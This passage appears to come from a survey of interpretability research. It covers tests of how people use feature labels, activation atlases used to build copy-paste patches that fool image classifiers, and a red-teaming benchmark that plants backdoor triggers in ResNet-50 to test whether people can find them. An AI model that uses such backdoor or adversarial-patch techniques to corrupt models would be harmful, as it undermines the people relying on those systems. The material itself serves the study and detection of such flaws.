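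The survey's introduction told people to expect it to take about ten minutes. A complete set of answers was 24 phrases, so this would allow about 25 seconds for each, including time to read the instructions. The ten minutes was only an estimate for prospective participants, and it doesn't show which labels took people longer to understand.

### Ratings from people who could test their own inputs

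Other studies gave people the feedback the survey lacked, but asked for their opinions instead of counting successes. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual tool for exploring SAE features. A user types in a concept, finds features with similar labels, and tests a feature by entering text and viewing its activation on each token.

An expert user's demonstration shows why this feedback is valuable. While exploring features related to superheroes, the user found one that seemed to be about heroic films. It fired on entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter, but not on traditional heroes such as Hercules and Sun Wukong, the Monkey King. The user concluded that the feature was specific to characters from franchises. Without this feedback, someone writing inputs from a label about heroes might have offered Hercules and never learned that the feature didn't fire.

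For the user study, Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had already taken part in research on language models. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had another 20 minutes to choose their own subject and find and validate at least one feature for it. The students thus went from a concept to a feature, the reverse of writing an input from a given label.

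The students rated every part of the tool above 4 out of 5 on average. The view for testing inputs got 4.42, and ten of the 12 students agreed that it helped them verify what a feature responds to. But Li and colleagues don't report how many students found a suitable feature, how long they took, or how many of the texts they typed activated a feature. The study also has no baseline, because every student had the full tool.

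High ratings are common for such tools. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 42 people designed chatbots with the help of a display based on the model's internals, and rated the display's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. However, people can find a display helpful and still do no better with it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes sessions in which participants had 30 minutes to explore a news classifier's features. The researchers left the task open so that participants could follow different strategies. This is a good way to learn how people use a tool, but it can't measure how long a task takes because participants have no shared goal.

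### What response times reveal

Response time is worth measuring because people often slow down, rather than make more mistakes, when an explanation is difficult. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed this with 900 people recruited online, 367 of whom met the criteria for the analysis. Participants read rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of fictional aliens, so nobody had prior knowledge of the subject, and answered questions such as whether a recommended meal fit the rules. Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often terms recurred.

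Each additional concept added about six seconds to the response time, and each additional line added about one. Accuracy showed no clear trend, and none of the variations in the rules had a statistically significant effect on it. If the researchers had recorded only right and wrong answers, they might have concluded that new concepts had no effect on readers. They had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead of accuracy.

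People were about 8 seconds faster in the food version and 13 seconds faster in the medical version when a recurring condition was spelled out in the rules instead of given a name. The researchers had expected naming it to help, because it makes the rules look tidier. Readers of structured labels also have to remember what "lexeme" and "field" mean, which could slow them down in a way that the activation scores in *Semantic Regexes* would not measure. But those terms stay the same from label to label, so readers may soon get used to them.

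Lage and colleagues analysed response times only for correct answers. They also excluded six people who took more than five minutes over a single question, assuming they had been distracted. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) instead excluded three survey responses that took less than ten minutes, when the median was about 30. Excluding slow or fast responses is risky in a test of writing inputs from labels, because the slowest people may be struggling with a bad label and the fastest may have a very good one.

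People may need far longer without a label. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five images that strongly activated a feature of an image model, said what they thought the feature detected, and then predicted its activations on images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features. A label could save part of that time, though this task is also more work than producing one input that succeeds.

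### The placebo explanation

People who receive an explanation may do well for reasons unrelated to its content. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, checked for this with a placebo group. They asked 796 people to choose which model in a pair would more accurately predict the prices of new Airbnb listings. Bar charts showed how much weight each model gave to details such as the number of bedrooms. For the placebo group, the weights in the charts were random numbers.

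The other charts came from ridge and lasso regression, two simple models whose weights serve as the explanation, or from SHAP, a popular method for explaining more complex models. The table gives the share of correct choices. Guessing would get 50%.

| Models compared | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using 19 details | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| Using 27 details | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
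| Overall | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

With 27 details, SHAP seems to add almost 20 points compared with guessing, but it adds about nine compared with the placebo. Overall, ridge and lasso did no better than random numbers.

Dinu and colleagues speculate that the placebo group scored 60% because people chose the model with the smaller error on the one example listing shown on the screen, although the instructions had warned against this. Always choosing that way would have been right on six of the ten 27-detail examples and five of the ten 19-detail ones, which closely matches both placebo figures. No group worked without a chart, so the study can't show whether random weights are worse than no chart at all.

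The natural placebo for a feature label is a real label from a different feature. It looks just as credible and takes as long to read, but contains no information about the feature being tested. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) includes a similar control for image models, replacing the pictures that illustrate a feature with pictures that carry little or no information about it. People shown these replacements should be right half the time if the test measures only understanding of the feature.

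A placebo group is especially useful when people can see activations as they write, because they will sometimes succeed just by trying enough passages. The invented feature 4117 fires on 2% of random passages, so someone who tries ten unrelated passages has an 18% chance of activating it ($1 - 0.98^{10}$), even with a useless label. For a feature that fires on 1 passage in 1,000, the chance is 1%.

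### Scoring a timed test

Researchers need to define success before running a timed test. "Monday" would count as a success for the days-of-the-week feature if any activation were enough, but probably not if the text had to reach half the recorded maximum, the threshold in *SAEExplainer*. Reporting results for both definitions would show whether people fail to activate the feature at all or activate it only weakly. Timing should start when the label or examples appear, so that the time for working from examples includes reading the ten passages.

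Four groups would cover the main comparisons. One gets the correct label, one a wrong label, one the texts that the explainer saw, and one only a box that shows the activation for whatever they type. The wrong-label group may do worse than the group with only the box, and the difference would show how much people lose by trusting a bad label. The group with example texts needs a rule against copying, because its members could otherwise succeed in seconds by retyping one. Requiring a text on a new subject would be fairer than banning words from the examples, because some features fire only on a particular word.

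Failures are the hardest part to score. In an invented test, twenty people each have 300 seconds to activate a feature, ten using its label and ten using examples. With the label, six people succeed, after 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and four fail. With examples, nine succeed, at ten-second intervals from 60 to 140 seconds, and one fails.

| Measure | Label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successes out of ten | 6 | 9 |
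| Successes within 60 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| Median time of the successes | 50 s | 100 s |
| Median of all ten attempts | 105 s | 105 s |
| Mean time, with failures counted as 300 seconds | 156 s | 120 s |
| Total time spent per success | 260 s | 133 s |

Comparing only successful attempts, as Lage and colleagues did with correct answers, suggests that the label halves the time, but it leaves out four people from the label group and only one from the examples group. Counting each failure as 300 seconds reverses the ranking, with totals of 1,560 seconds for the label and 1,200 for the examples. The median of all ten attempts is the same for both groups.

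The time limit also affects the ranking. If $L$ is the limit in seconds and is at least 140, so that it cuts off none of the successes, the two means are

$$\bar T_{\text{label}} = \frac{360 + 4L}{10}, \qquad \bar T_{\text{examples}} = \frac{900 + L}{10}$$

The two means are equal when $L = 180$. With a shorter limit the label has the lower mean, and with a longer one the examples do. At 120 seconds, for instance, the means are 84 for the label and 99 for the examples, even though two of the people with examples would have succeeded soon afterwards. Participants in *Neural Transparency*, both with and without the display, said that ten minutes was too short to refine their chatbots fully, so researchers should try out a limit before adopting it. Ideally, a report would give the share of people who had succeeded by each moment, so that readers could work out the result for any shorter limit.

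In this example the label works quickly or not at all, which suggests trying it briefly and then turning to the examples. Suppose people switch after 60 seconds, and those for whom the label failed do as well with the examples as anyone else. About 94% would succeed within the limit, with an average time of 119 seconds, compared with 120 seconds with examples alone. The six people for whom the label fails each lose a minute, which offsets nearly all the time the other four save. Giving people both at once might work better, although the language model that Tian and colleagues tested did worse with both than with examples alone.

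Ten attempts per group are far too few to compare labels with examples. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as six successes against nine would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Recruiting more people for one feature would not be enough, because some features are much easier than others. Dinu and colleagues found that differences between their ten examples were larger than almost every other effect they estimated, including most of those for the type of explanation. A test of labels should therefore use many randomly chosen features, including those with bad labels, and have every group attempt each one.

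It should also use more than one label per feature, because a person who fails with one label might succeed with another from the same explainer. *Semantic Regexes* gave its explainer different random samples of the same feature's activating texts. The explainer produced identical structured labels 33.6% of the time, and identical plain-language labels of the kind used in the user study 0% of the time.

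## People using explanations to find what fools an image classifier

People have gone further with image classifiers, the networks that sort pictures into categories, than with language models. They have studied an explanation of a network, guessed what might fool it, and found that pasting this trigger into a picture produced a wrong answer. The clearest cases date from 2019 and 2020 and involve networks far simpler than today's.

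Some of these explanations were pictures, either photographs that activate a feature or images that a computer generated to activate it. Others were labels, written in words or as logical formulas. People found the best-known triggers using pictures, so these triggers are only indirect evidence that labels are useful.

### Reading noodles off a map

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (March 2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published the activation atlas, a map of what InceptionV1 represents. They built it from a million photographs. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to every patch of an image, so they picked one patch at random from each photograph and recorded one layer's activations there. An algorithm then arranged the lists of activations on a flat surface, with similar lists close together. The researchers drew a grid over the surface,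 averaged the lists in each cell, and generated an image for each average that would produce similar activations. One region of the map shows fur and animal heads, another beaches and water, and another lettering.

Each cell is also labelled with the category it most supports. To compare two categories, Carter and colleagues arranged the synthetic images from left to right by which category they supported more. The map for "frying pan" and "wok" shows the expected pan shapes, but the wok side also has something that looks like noodles. The network had apparently learned to treat noodles as evidence for a wok. Carter and colleagues tested this by adding noodles to photographs of frying pans, and OpenAI reports that noodles in the corner fooled the model 45% of the time.

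On the map comparing grey whales with great white sharks, one image on the shark side resembled a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the classifier's answer to "great white shark", while a larger one changed it to "baseball". A detector for steam locomotives also seemed to respond to divers' air tanks, which suggested that adding a locomotive to a photograph of a snorkeller could change the answer to "scuba diver".

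OpenAI reports that, at best, these human-designed attacks worked 93% of the time. When Carter and colleagues tested ten sample patches on 1,000 images, the patches changed the answer to the intended category about 40% of the time, or about 50% if the researchers could choose the best corner and size for each image. They also tested patches of random noise, because any patch might change the answer just by covering part of the original object.

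These figures measure how often a patch worked once someone had found it, not how often a person who reads an atlas will find one. Carter and colleagues warn that some comparisons reveal no such patches and that some images on the map don't work as patches. The readers had also built the tool, and no one tried to guess triggers without it. Plenty of people could guess that noodles suggest a wok, but few would think of using a baseball to make the classifier label a whale as a shark, so the baseball is better evidence for the atlas.

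### Logical formulas as labels

A year later, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used automatically generated labels to alter images. Their labels are logical formulas built from a fixed list of concepts. For example, one neuron in a network that recognizes scenes is labeled "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

To find a formula, a program marks the places in a set of images where the neuron's activation is in its top 0.5%. People have already outlined every object in these images, so the program can measure how well each concept overlaps with the marked places. It keeps the ten best concepts, extends them with AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best results and repeats. The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

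$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{places where the neuron fires and the formula holds}}{\text{places where at least one of the two is true}}$$

A formula scores well only if its sensitivity and coverage are both high. Among the invented labels for feature 4117, "lights that guide ships or aircraft" would score 180/230, or 0.78, "mentions of lighthouses" would score 0.24, and "signals and warnings of any kind" would score 0.10.

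The real neurons averaged 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, which is about the level of the "signals and warnings" label. The longer formulas could still correct serious mistakes. One neuron's best single-concept label was "bullring", but longer formulas showed that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Mu and Andreas studied the last layer before the answer, where a single number gives each neuron's influence on each category. Suppose a neuron with the formula "water and not blue" strongly supports "swamp". A person could read the formula, paste a patch of brown river into a photograph of a field, and expect the score for "swamp" to rise. Mu and Andreas call their own copy-paste examples crude but report that the edits changed the model's behaviour predictably. The examples show that a formula can lead a person to an edit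 that fools the classifier, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would succeed.

Labels may be most useful here when they reveal a shortcut. Mu and Andreas also labelled neurons in a small language network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One neuron fires when the first sentence mentions a man and the second doesn't, and it pushes the network towards answering "contradiction". The better a formula described a neuron in this network, the less accurate the network was when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network, accuracy was higher when better-described neurons fired, though the correlation was weaker (0.31). Neurons that a simple rule can describe may therefore be a good place to look for inputs that fool a network, at least when the task is too complex for simple rules.

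La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, objected that the formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and proposed separate formulas for different ranges of activation. The highest range may be enough for pasting an object into a picture, since the aim is to make the neuron fire strongly.

### Labels in words, for auditing and editing

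Formulas can only use concepts from a fixed list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this limit with MILAN, a system that labels neurons in ordinary phrases. They had people describe what the most strongly activating image regions had in common for each of 20,000 neurons. With three descriptions per neuron, this gave them 60,000 examples for training MILAN, which scores a possible description $d$ as follows:

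$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

Here $E$ is a set of 15 images that strongly activate the neuron, with the active regions marked. The first term is high if a person would likely use the description for those images. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people would use for almost any neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's labels to check whether blurring the faces in training photographs stops a network from learning to detect faces. They searched the labels of neurons in 12 networks trained on blurred photographs for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons that respond to human faces, compared with 213 in similar networks trained on ordinary photographs. A few of the 142 appeared to respond mostly to women's faces or to Asian faces. The labels made this search manageable, but it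 could have missed any face neuron that MILAN had mislabelled. MILAN does make such mistakes, such as giving the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responds to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

Hernandez and colleagues also used labels to repair a network with a known fault. They trained it on photographs from ten categories, and half the photographs had the correct category name written in the corner. The network learned to rely on the writing. Its accuracy was 69.9% on ordinary test photographs and 58.8% on photographs with randomly chosen names in the corner. Using MILAN's labels, the researchers identified 300 of 1,024 neurons as related to text. They ranked these by how much accuracy on ordinary photographs fell when each was removed, then deleted them in order, starting with the smallest drop. Deleting 13 neurons raised accuracy on the photographs with random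 names by 4.9 points, a little under half of the 11.1-point gap.

This experiment has the kind of baseline the atlas lacked. When Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the neurons in the same way but without the labels, deleting neurons improved accuracy by less than one point. The labels therefore added about four points. Part of this came from using the misleading photographs to decide when to stop deleting, and without those photographs the improvement was 3.1 points. The researchers had also created the fault themselves, so the labels helped them locate a known fault in the network, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

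### Twelve planted triggers

It is hard to check whether someone has found a real flaw in an ordinary network. If they find nothing, either the tool failed or there was nothing to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting the flaws themselves. They trained a network to give a particular wrong answer whenever a particular trigger was present, then tested whether people could identify the trigger. Because the researchers had chosen the trigger, they could check people's answers against it.

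They planted 12 triggers in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 1,000 categories:

| Type | Number | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 4 | A small picture anywhere in the image | A smiley emoji leads to "bullfrog" |
| Style | 4 | A texture applied to the whole image | A jellybean texture turns a piggy bank into a "ruler" |
| Natural feature | 4 | An ordinary object in the scene | A fork leads to "cicada" |

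For each patch or style trigger, Casper and colleagues altered and relabelled one in 3,000 training images. For natural features, they relabelled about one in 1,500 images that already contained the object. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one category of image, like the jellybeans on piggy banks. Every patch and style trigger fooled the network on at least 80% of the relevant images, and all but one of the natural features did so on at least 40%. The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have raised suspicion.

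The first test covered 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even on images that contained a patch trigger, 15 of the 16 couldn't consistently beat a simple program that marks edges. These tools also need an image that contains the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

The main test used nine methods, seven from earlier work and two new. Each method produces images likely to cause the wrong answer, without being given the trigger. For each trigger, participants saw a method's ten best images and had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. There was one survey for each method and one that combined all nine. Each survey went to 100 people, 1,000 in all, and had 12 trigger questions and an attention check.

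| Method | What participants saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Patches reconstructed by a tool from computer security | No convincing success |
| Fourier visualization, inner neurons | Synthetic images for ten neurons linked to the wrong answer | No convincing success |
| Fourier visualization, output neuron | Synthetic images for the wrong answer itself | No convincing success |
| CPPN visualization, inner neurons | As above for inner neurons, drawn by a small network | Worse than for the output neuron |
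| CPPN visualization, output neuron | As above for the output, drawn by a small network | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Patches optimized pixel by pixel to cause the wrong answer | Between the best and the worst |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | Patches from an image generator, adjusted to cause the wrong answer | Among the best |
| The same, with a retrained generator (new) | A wider variety of such patches | Among the best |
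| SNAFUE (new) | Natural images that affect the network much as those patches do | Among the best |

People identified the trigger no more than half the time overall with any single method. They did best with all nine methods combined, because the methods failed on different triggers. None of the methods worked in general for the four style triggers, which lowered the averages. If people were only guessing on those four, a method with an overall success rate of 50% would have had a rate of about 69% on the other eight.

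The 12.5% from guessing is a reasonable baseline here, unlike in the wok example, because Casper and colleagues chose the wrong answers at random and nothing about a cicada suggests a fork. The methods that did well therefore gave people information they could not have worked out for themselves. But picking a fork from eight options is much easier than thinking of it unprompted, which someone investigating a real network would have to do.

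Casper and colleagues selected the ten inner neurons that most increased the score for the wrong answer, yet pictures of what activates them helped people less than pictures for that answer itself. They conclude that it is difficult to learn about a model's overall behaviour from certain internal neurons alone. Labels for those neurons might well have the same problem, but they did not test labels or SAE features.

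Casper and colleagues caution that the benchmark has only 12 triggers and that planting a trigger creates an unusually strong link between it and the answer, so real flaws may be harder to find. They also don't take failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is worthless.

SNAFUE automatically searches a collection of natural images. Casper and colleagues used it to reproduce copy-paste attacks that people had found by hand in earlier work, which suggests that finding triggers may not require a person to read an explanation.

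In 2024 the benchmark became a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four featured entries, which set a new record on the benchmark. The paper reports that helping people diagnose planted triggers reliably was still difficult.

The third-placed entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), explains each category in words. It searches a large set of words and phrases for the concepts that would most increase the category's score. These concepts label the network's answers rather than its internal features. The competition also included four secret triggers, and the team used the tool to identify all of them. This is the best evidence here that verbal explanations can lead people to an unknown flaw. However, four successes by one team that knew its own tool well are a small sample,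 and they are weak evidence of how an ordinary user would do. Researchers have since planted hidden behaviours in language models for similar tests.

### Photographs against synthetic images

Plain photographs may explain features better than synthetic images like those in the atlas. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activate a feature very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

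People were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, which also let them answer about 3.7 seconds faster. They did little better than guessing with no references. The main experiment had only ten participants, but another with 23 confirmed the advantage of photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and using features that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret didn't help much either.

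Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline, but the photographs helped people predict activations better than the synthetic images did. Carter and colleagues might therefore have been able to find the noodles with an atlas made of photographs instead of synthetic images. The result doesn't show that they would have, because predicting activation is easier than finding a trigger.

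In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues tested more directly whether people understood what causes a neuron to activate. They asked people which of two patches of a photograph would change a neuron's activation more if covered up. Seeing synthetic images helped people answer, but not substantially more than seeing photographs did.

High scores in tests with two options are partly misleading, because people can succeed by ruling out the wrong option. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* shows the size of this effect with a control that used uninformative pictures. People were right 53% of the time for one network and 60% for another, ResNet-50, rather than the expected 50%. In an earlier study, people had scored 83% with ResNet-50 and 80% with the first network. Subtracting the control scores reverses that order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the first network.

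Ruling out options probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs. Borowski and colleagues also tested people who saw a single strongly activating image, with no weakly activating images to help them rule out options. People still did better with photographs, by 73% to 65%.

### Checking labels against all the images

Many tests of verbal labels for image features were easier to pass than any of these. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), for example, three people rated how well each neuron's label matched the ten images that activated the neuron most. A label can do well in such a test even if the neuron doesn't activate on most images that fit the label.

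*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026, at the computer vision conference CVPR) compares labels with a neuron's activations across a whole collection of images. It uses existing images, whereas CoSy generates new ones from a label. Raters see a label and 15 images and select those that fit. The label's score is the correlation between the raters' judgements and the neuron's activations.

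In the first version of *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check every image would cost about $600 for a single label. To reduce the cost, they use about one-thirtieth as many images, mainly choosing those that affect the correlation most, and correct for the uneven sampling.

They also had to deal with mistakes, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a rare concept, as for a rare feature, false alarms then far outnumber correct answers. Taking a majority vote isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and two of three raters say it is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is:

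$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.13 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.13 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.87 \times 0.99} \approx 0.06$$

If all three say so, it rises to about 0.75. Using these probabilities instead of votes reduced the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five. Together the two methods cut the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

Every labelling method performed poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues report correlations of about 0.2 at best, so the best method's labels accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in activation. Methods that used language models to write labels did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focused on the strongest activations and produced labels that were too specific. Such a label could still help someone build a trigger, but it would be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on ordinary photographs.

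### Pointing to a feature and naming it

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people had to produce the explanation themselves. The paper reports results from 377 participants on SAE features from six image models. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs with heatmaps of where the feature fires. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. Others described the feature in words and said how confident they were.

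| Model | Score for location | Score for description | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| DINOv3 | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

ViT-B and ViT-S were trained on photographs labeled with category names. The other four are foundation models, which are trained to produce representations useful for many tasks. People found the foundation models' features harder to locate and describe, although they located the features of ViT-S and DINOv3 almost equally well.

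In the location task, a click at a spot with the feature's average activation is supposed to score 50, the same as random clicking. If $p$ is the share of the image with lower activation than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ is the share with below-average activation, the score as a fraction of 1 is:

$$s = \frac{p}{2p_\mu} \ \text{ if } p < p_\mu, \qquad s = \frac12 + \frac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

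Random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5p_\mu$ under this formula, which is 0.5 only when half of the image is below average. If a feature fires in a small area and 80% of the image is below average, random clicks would average 0.35. The chance level therefore still varies between features, which is the problem the formula was meant to solve. The ranking of the models probably still holds, because models whose features fire in small areas tended to score highest, and a lower chance level makes their scores more impressive.

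The descriptions are harder to judge. A machine scored them by comparing each one with cropped pieces of the feature's top photographs. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of an unrelated feature would average about 0.19, so people's descriptions carried information. But no one tested whether another person could use them, for example by giving one participant's description to another, without the photographs, and asking them to click on the right spot. Participants' confidence is not a good substitute for such a test, because it was highest for DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating.

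## Strengthening or suppressing a labelled feature

Steering changes a feature's activation without changing the network's input, unlike pasting noodles into a photograph. It seems to be the most direct use of a label, since someone who wants a chatbot to stop mentioning coffee could find a feature labelled "coffee" and turn it down. But a label written from the texts that activate a feature can miss what the feature does to the output. For example, it would miss the effect of the feature EleutherAI found that promotes "she" and "her".

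### Adding a direction to the activations

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at one layer. Wang and colleagues write the step as

$$x^{\text{steer}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

Here $x$ is the layer's list of activations, $v_f$ is the feature's direction, $m_f$ is a typical size for the feature, such as its highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $m_f$ is 40 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the researcher adds $20v_f$ to $x$, and every later layer uses the altered activations. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the feature. In a variant called clamping, the researcher fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value regardless of the text.

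The best-known success is Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature. In 2024 the company clamped it to ten times its usual maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount a milder case from the same project in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum changed the model's advice for reaching a grocery store down the street from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". These cases show that a labelled feature can control a model's output in the way its label suggests, but not that most can.

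Even a suitable feature needs the right strength. If the push is too weak the output stays the same, and if it is too strong the text falls apart. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, raised a feature labelled as purchasing activities and at high strength got little more than the word "purchase", over and over. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, therefore has a language model grade each steered text from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept appears ($C$), whether the text still relates to the user's instruction ($I$), and whether it is fluent ($F$). The steering score is their harmonic mean:

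$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. Invented grades for one feature at four strengths show the effect:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Too strong | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary average would give 1.33 to the first text, which has no trace of the concept.

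### Labels built from the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on texts about business and competition. When active, it makes words related to war more likely, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone relying on a label written from the activating texts would expect strengthening the feature to produce more text about business, but would get more words related to war. Huang and colleagues had already found little sign that GPT-2 XL's neurons played the causal role their labels implied.

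To capture the output side, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of building labels. Vocabulary projection needs no text at all. It multiplies the feature's direction by the table of numbers that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token:

$$w = W_U\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

The explainer, GPT-4o mini, then receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in $w$ and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a label. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random snippets with and without the feature clamped to a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores changed most. For every neuron in Gemma 2 2B, projection needs about 140 times less computation than collecting activating texts, and TokenChange about 390 times less.

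Each label went through two tests. The input test, which *SAEExplainer* also used, compares sentences written from the label with unrelated ones. In the output test, the model continued short openings such as "I think" while the labelled feature was steered, and did the same for two random features. A language model then read the label and the three sets of texts and picked the set that matched the label. By guessing, it would be right a third of the time.

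The table gives the share of labels that passed, for SAE features in two of the models.

| Evidence behind the label | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| TokenChange | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| One label from all three kinds of evidence | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |
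| The three labels joined together | 39% | 56% | 42% | 47% |

Labels written from both activating texts and promoted tokens did best, beating ordinary labels even on the input test. Labels based only on outputs have a less consistent advantage than the paper's summary suggests. In this table, they do about as well as ordinary labels on the output test and clearly worse on the input test. They did better on the output test for features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to), where projection labels passed 57% of the time and TokenChange labels 55%, compared with 49% for ordinary labels.

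The pass rates need adjusting for lucky guesses. If the judge guesses at random among the three sets whenever it doesn't recognize the right one, a pass rate of $s$ means it recognized the right set in $(3s-1)/2$ of cases. A pass rate of 49% then corresponds to a recognition rate of 24%, and 57% to 35%. The best combined labels reached a pass rate of about 66% on residual-stream features, which means the judge recognized the steered text for about half of them.

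Some of the failures come from the test. Half of the steered texts are produced by lowering the feature, and these may give no clue to what it represents. For a feature labelled as urgent global issues, all six texts with the feature raised mention an epidemic, an emergency or a crisis, while the six with it lowered are about old films, prices and software. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy.

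Ordinary and output-based labels often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features, and for 23 the output-based label was a more general version of the other. For another 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war, and for 13 they had no clear connection. Since the tests had already removed wrong labels, these 13 features seem to respond to one thing and promote another.

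People found it hard to judge how well labels described outputs. Six graduate students rated labels for 100 features, and as expected they preferred ordinary labels as descriptions of inputs and projection labels as descriptions of outputs. But the projection labels' lead on outputs was smaller than in the automatic test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that people struggle to notice slight changes spread over many texts. Three people who took the output test did worse than the language model.

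Output evidence also helped with "dead" features, for which Neuronpedia had no activating text on record. Of 1,850 dead features in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers got 576 to fire. Sentences that a language model wrote from the labels accounted for only 70 of these. In 423 cases, the marker that opens a text followed by a single token from the lists was enough. So the raw token lists were far more useful for this task than the labels written from them.

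### Label scores and steering scores

In October 2025, Wang and colleagues found only a weak link between how well an SAE's labels score and how well its features steer, so label scores give a user little help in choosing an SAE for steering. They studied 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they took 100 features and compared the labels' average detection score with the average AxBench score from steering the same features.

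The rank correlation, Kendall's $\tau$, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, this means that the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token ($\tau$ = 0.54), and disappeared in the densest ones.

The scoring method may account for part of even this weak relation between label scores and steering scores. The AxBench judge looks for the concept named in the label, so a wrong label lowers both scores. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so it can't help a user choose which of two coffee features in the same SAE to steer.

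### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. When they tried to replicate Anthropic's results with open tools (Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs for all 32 of its layers), they found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label.

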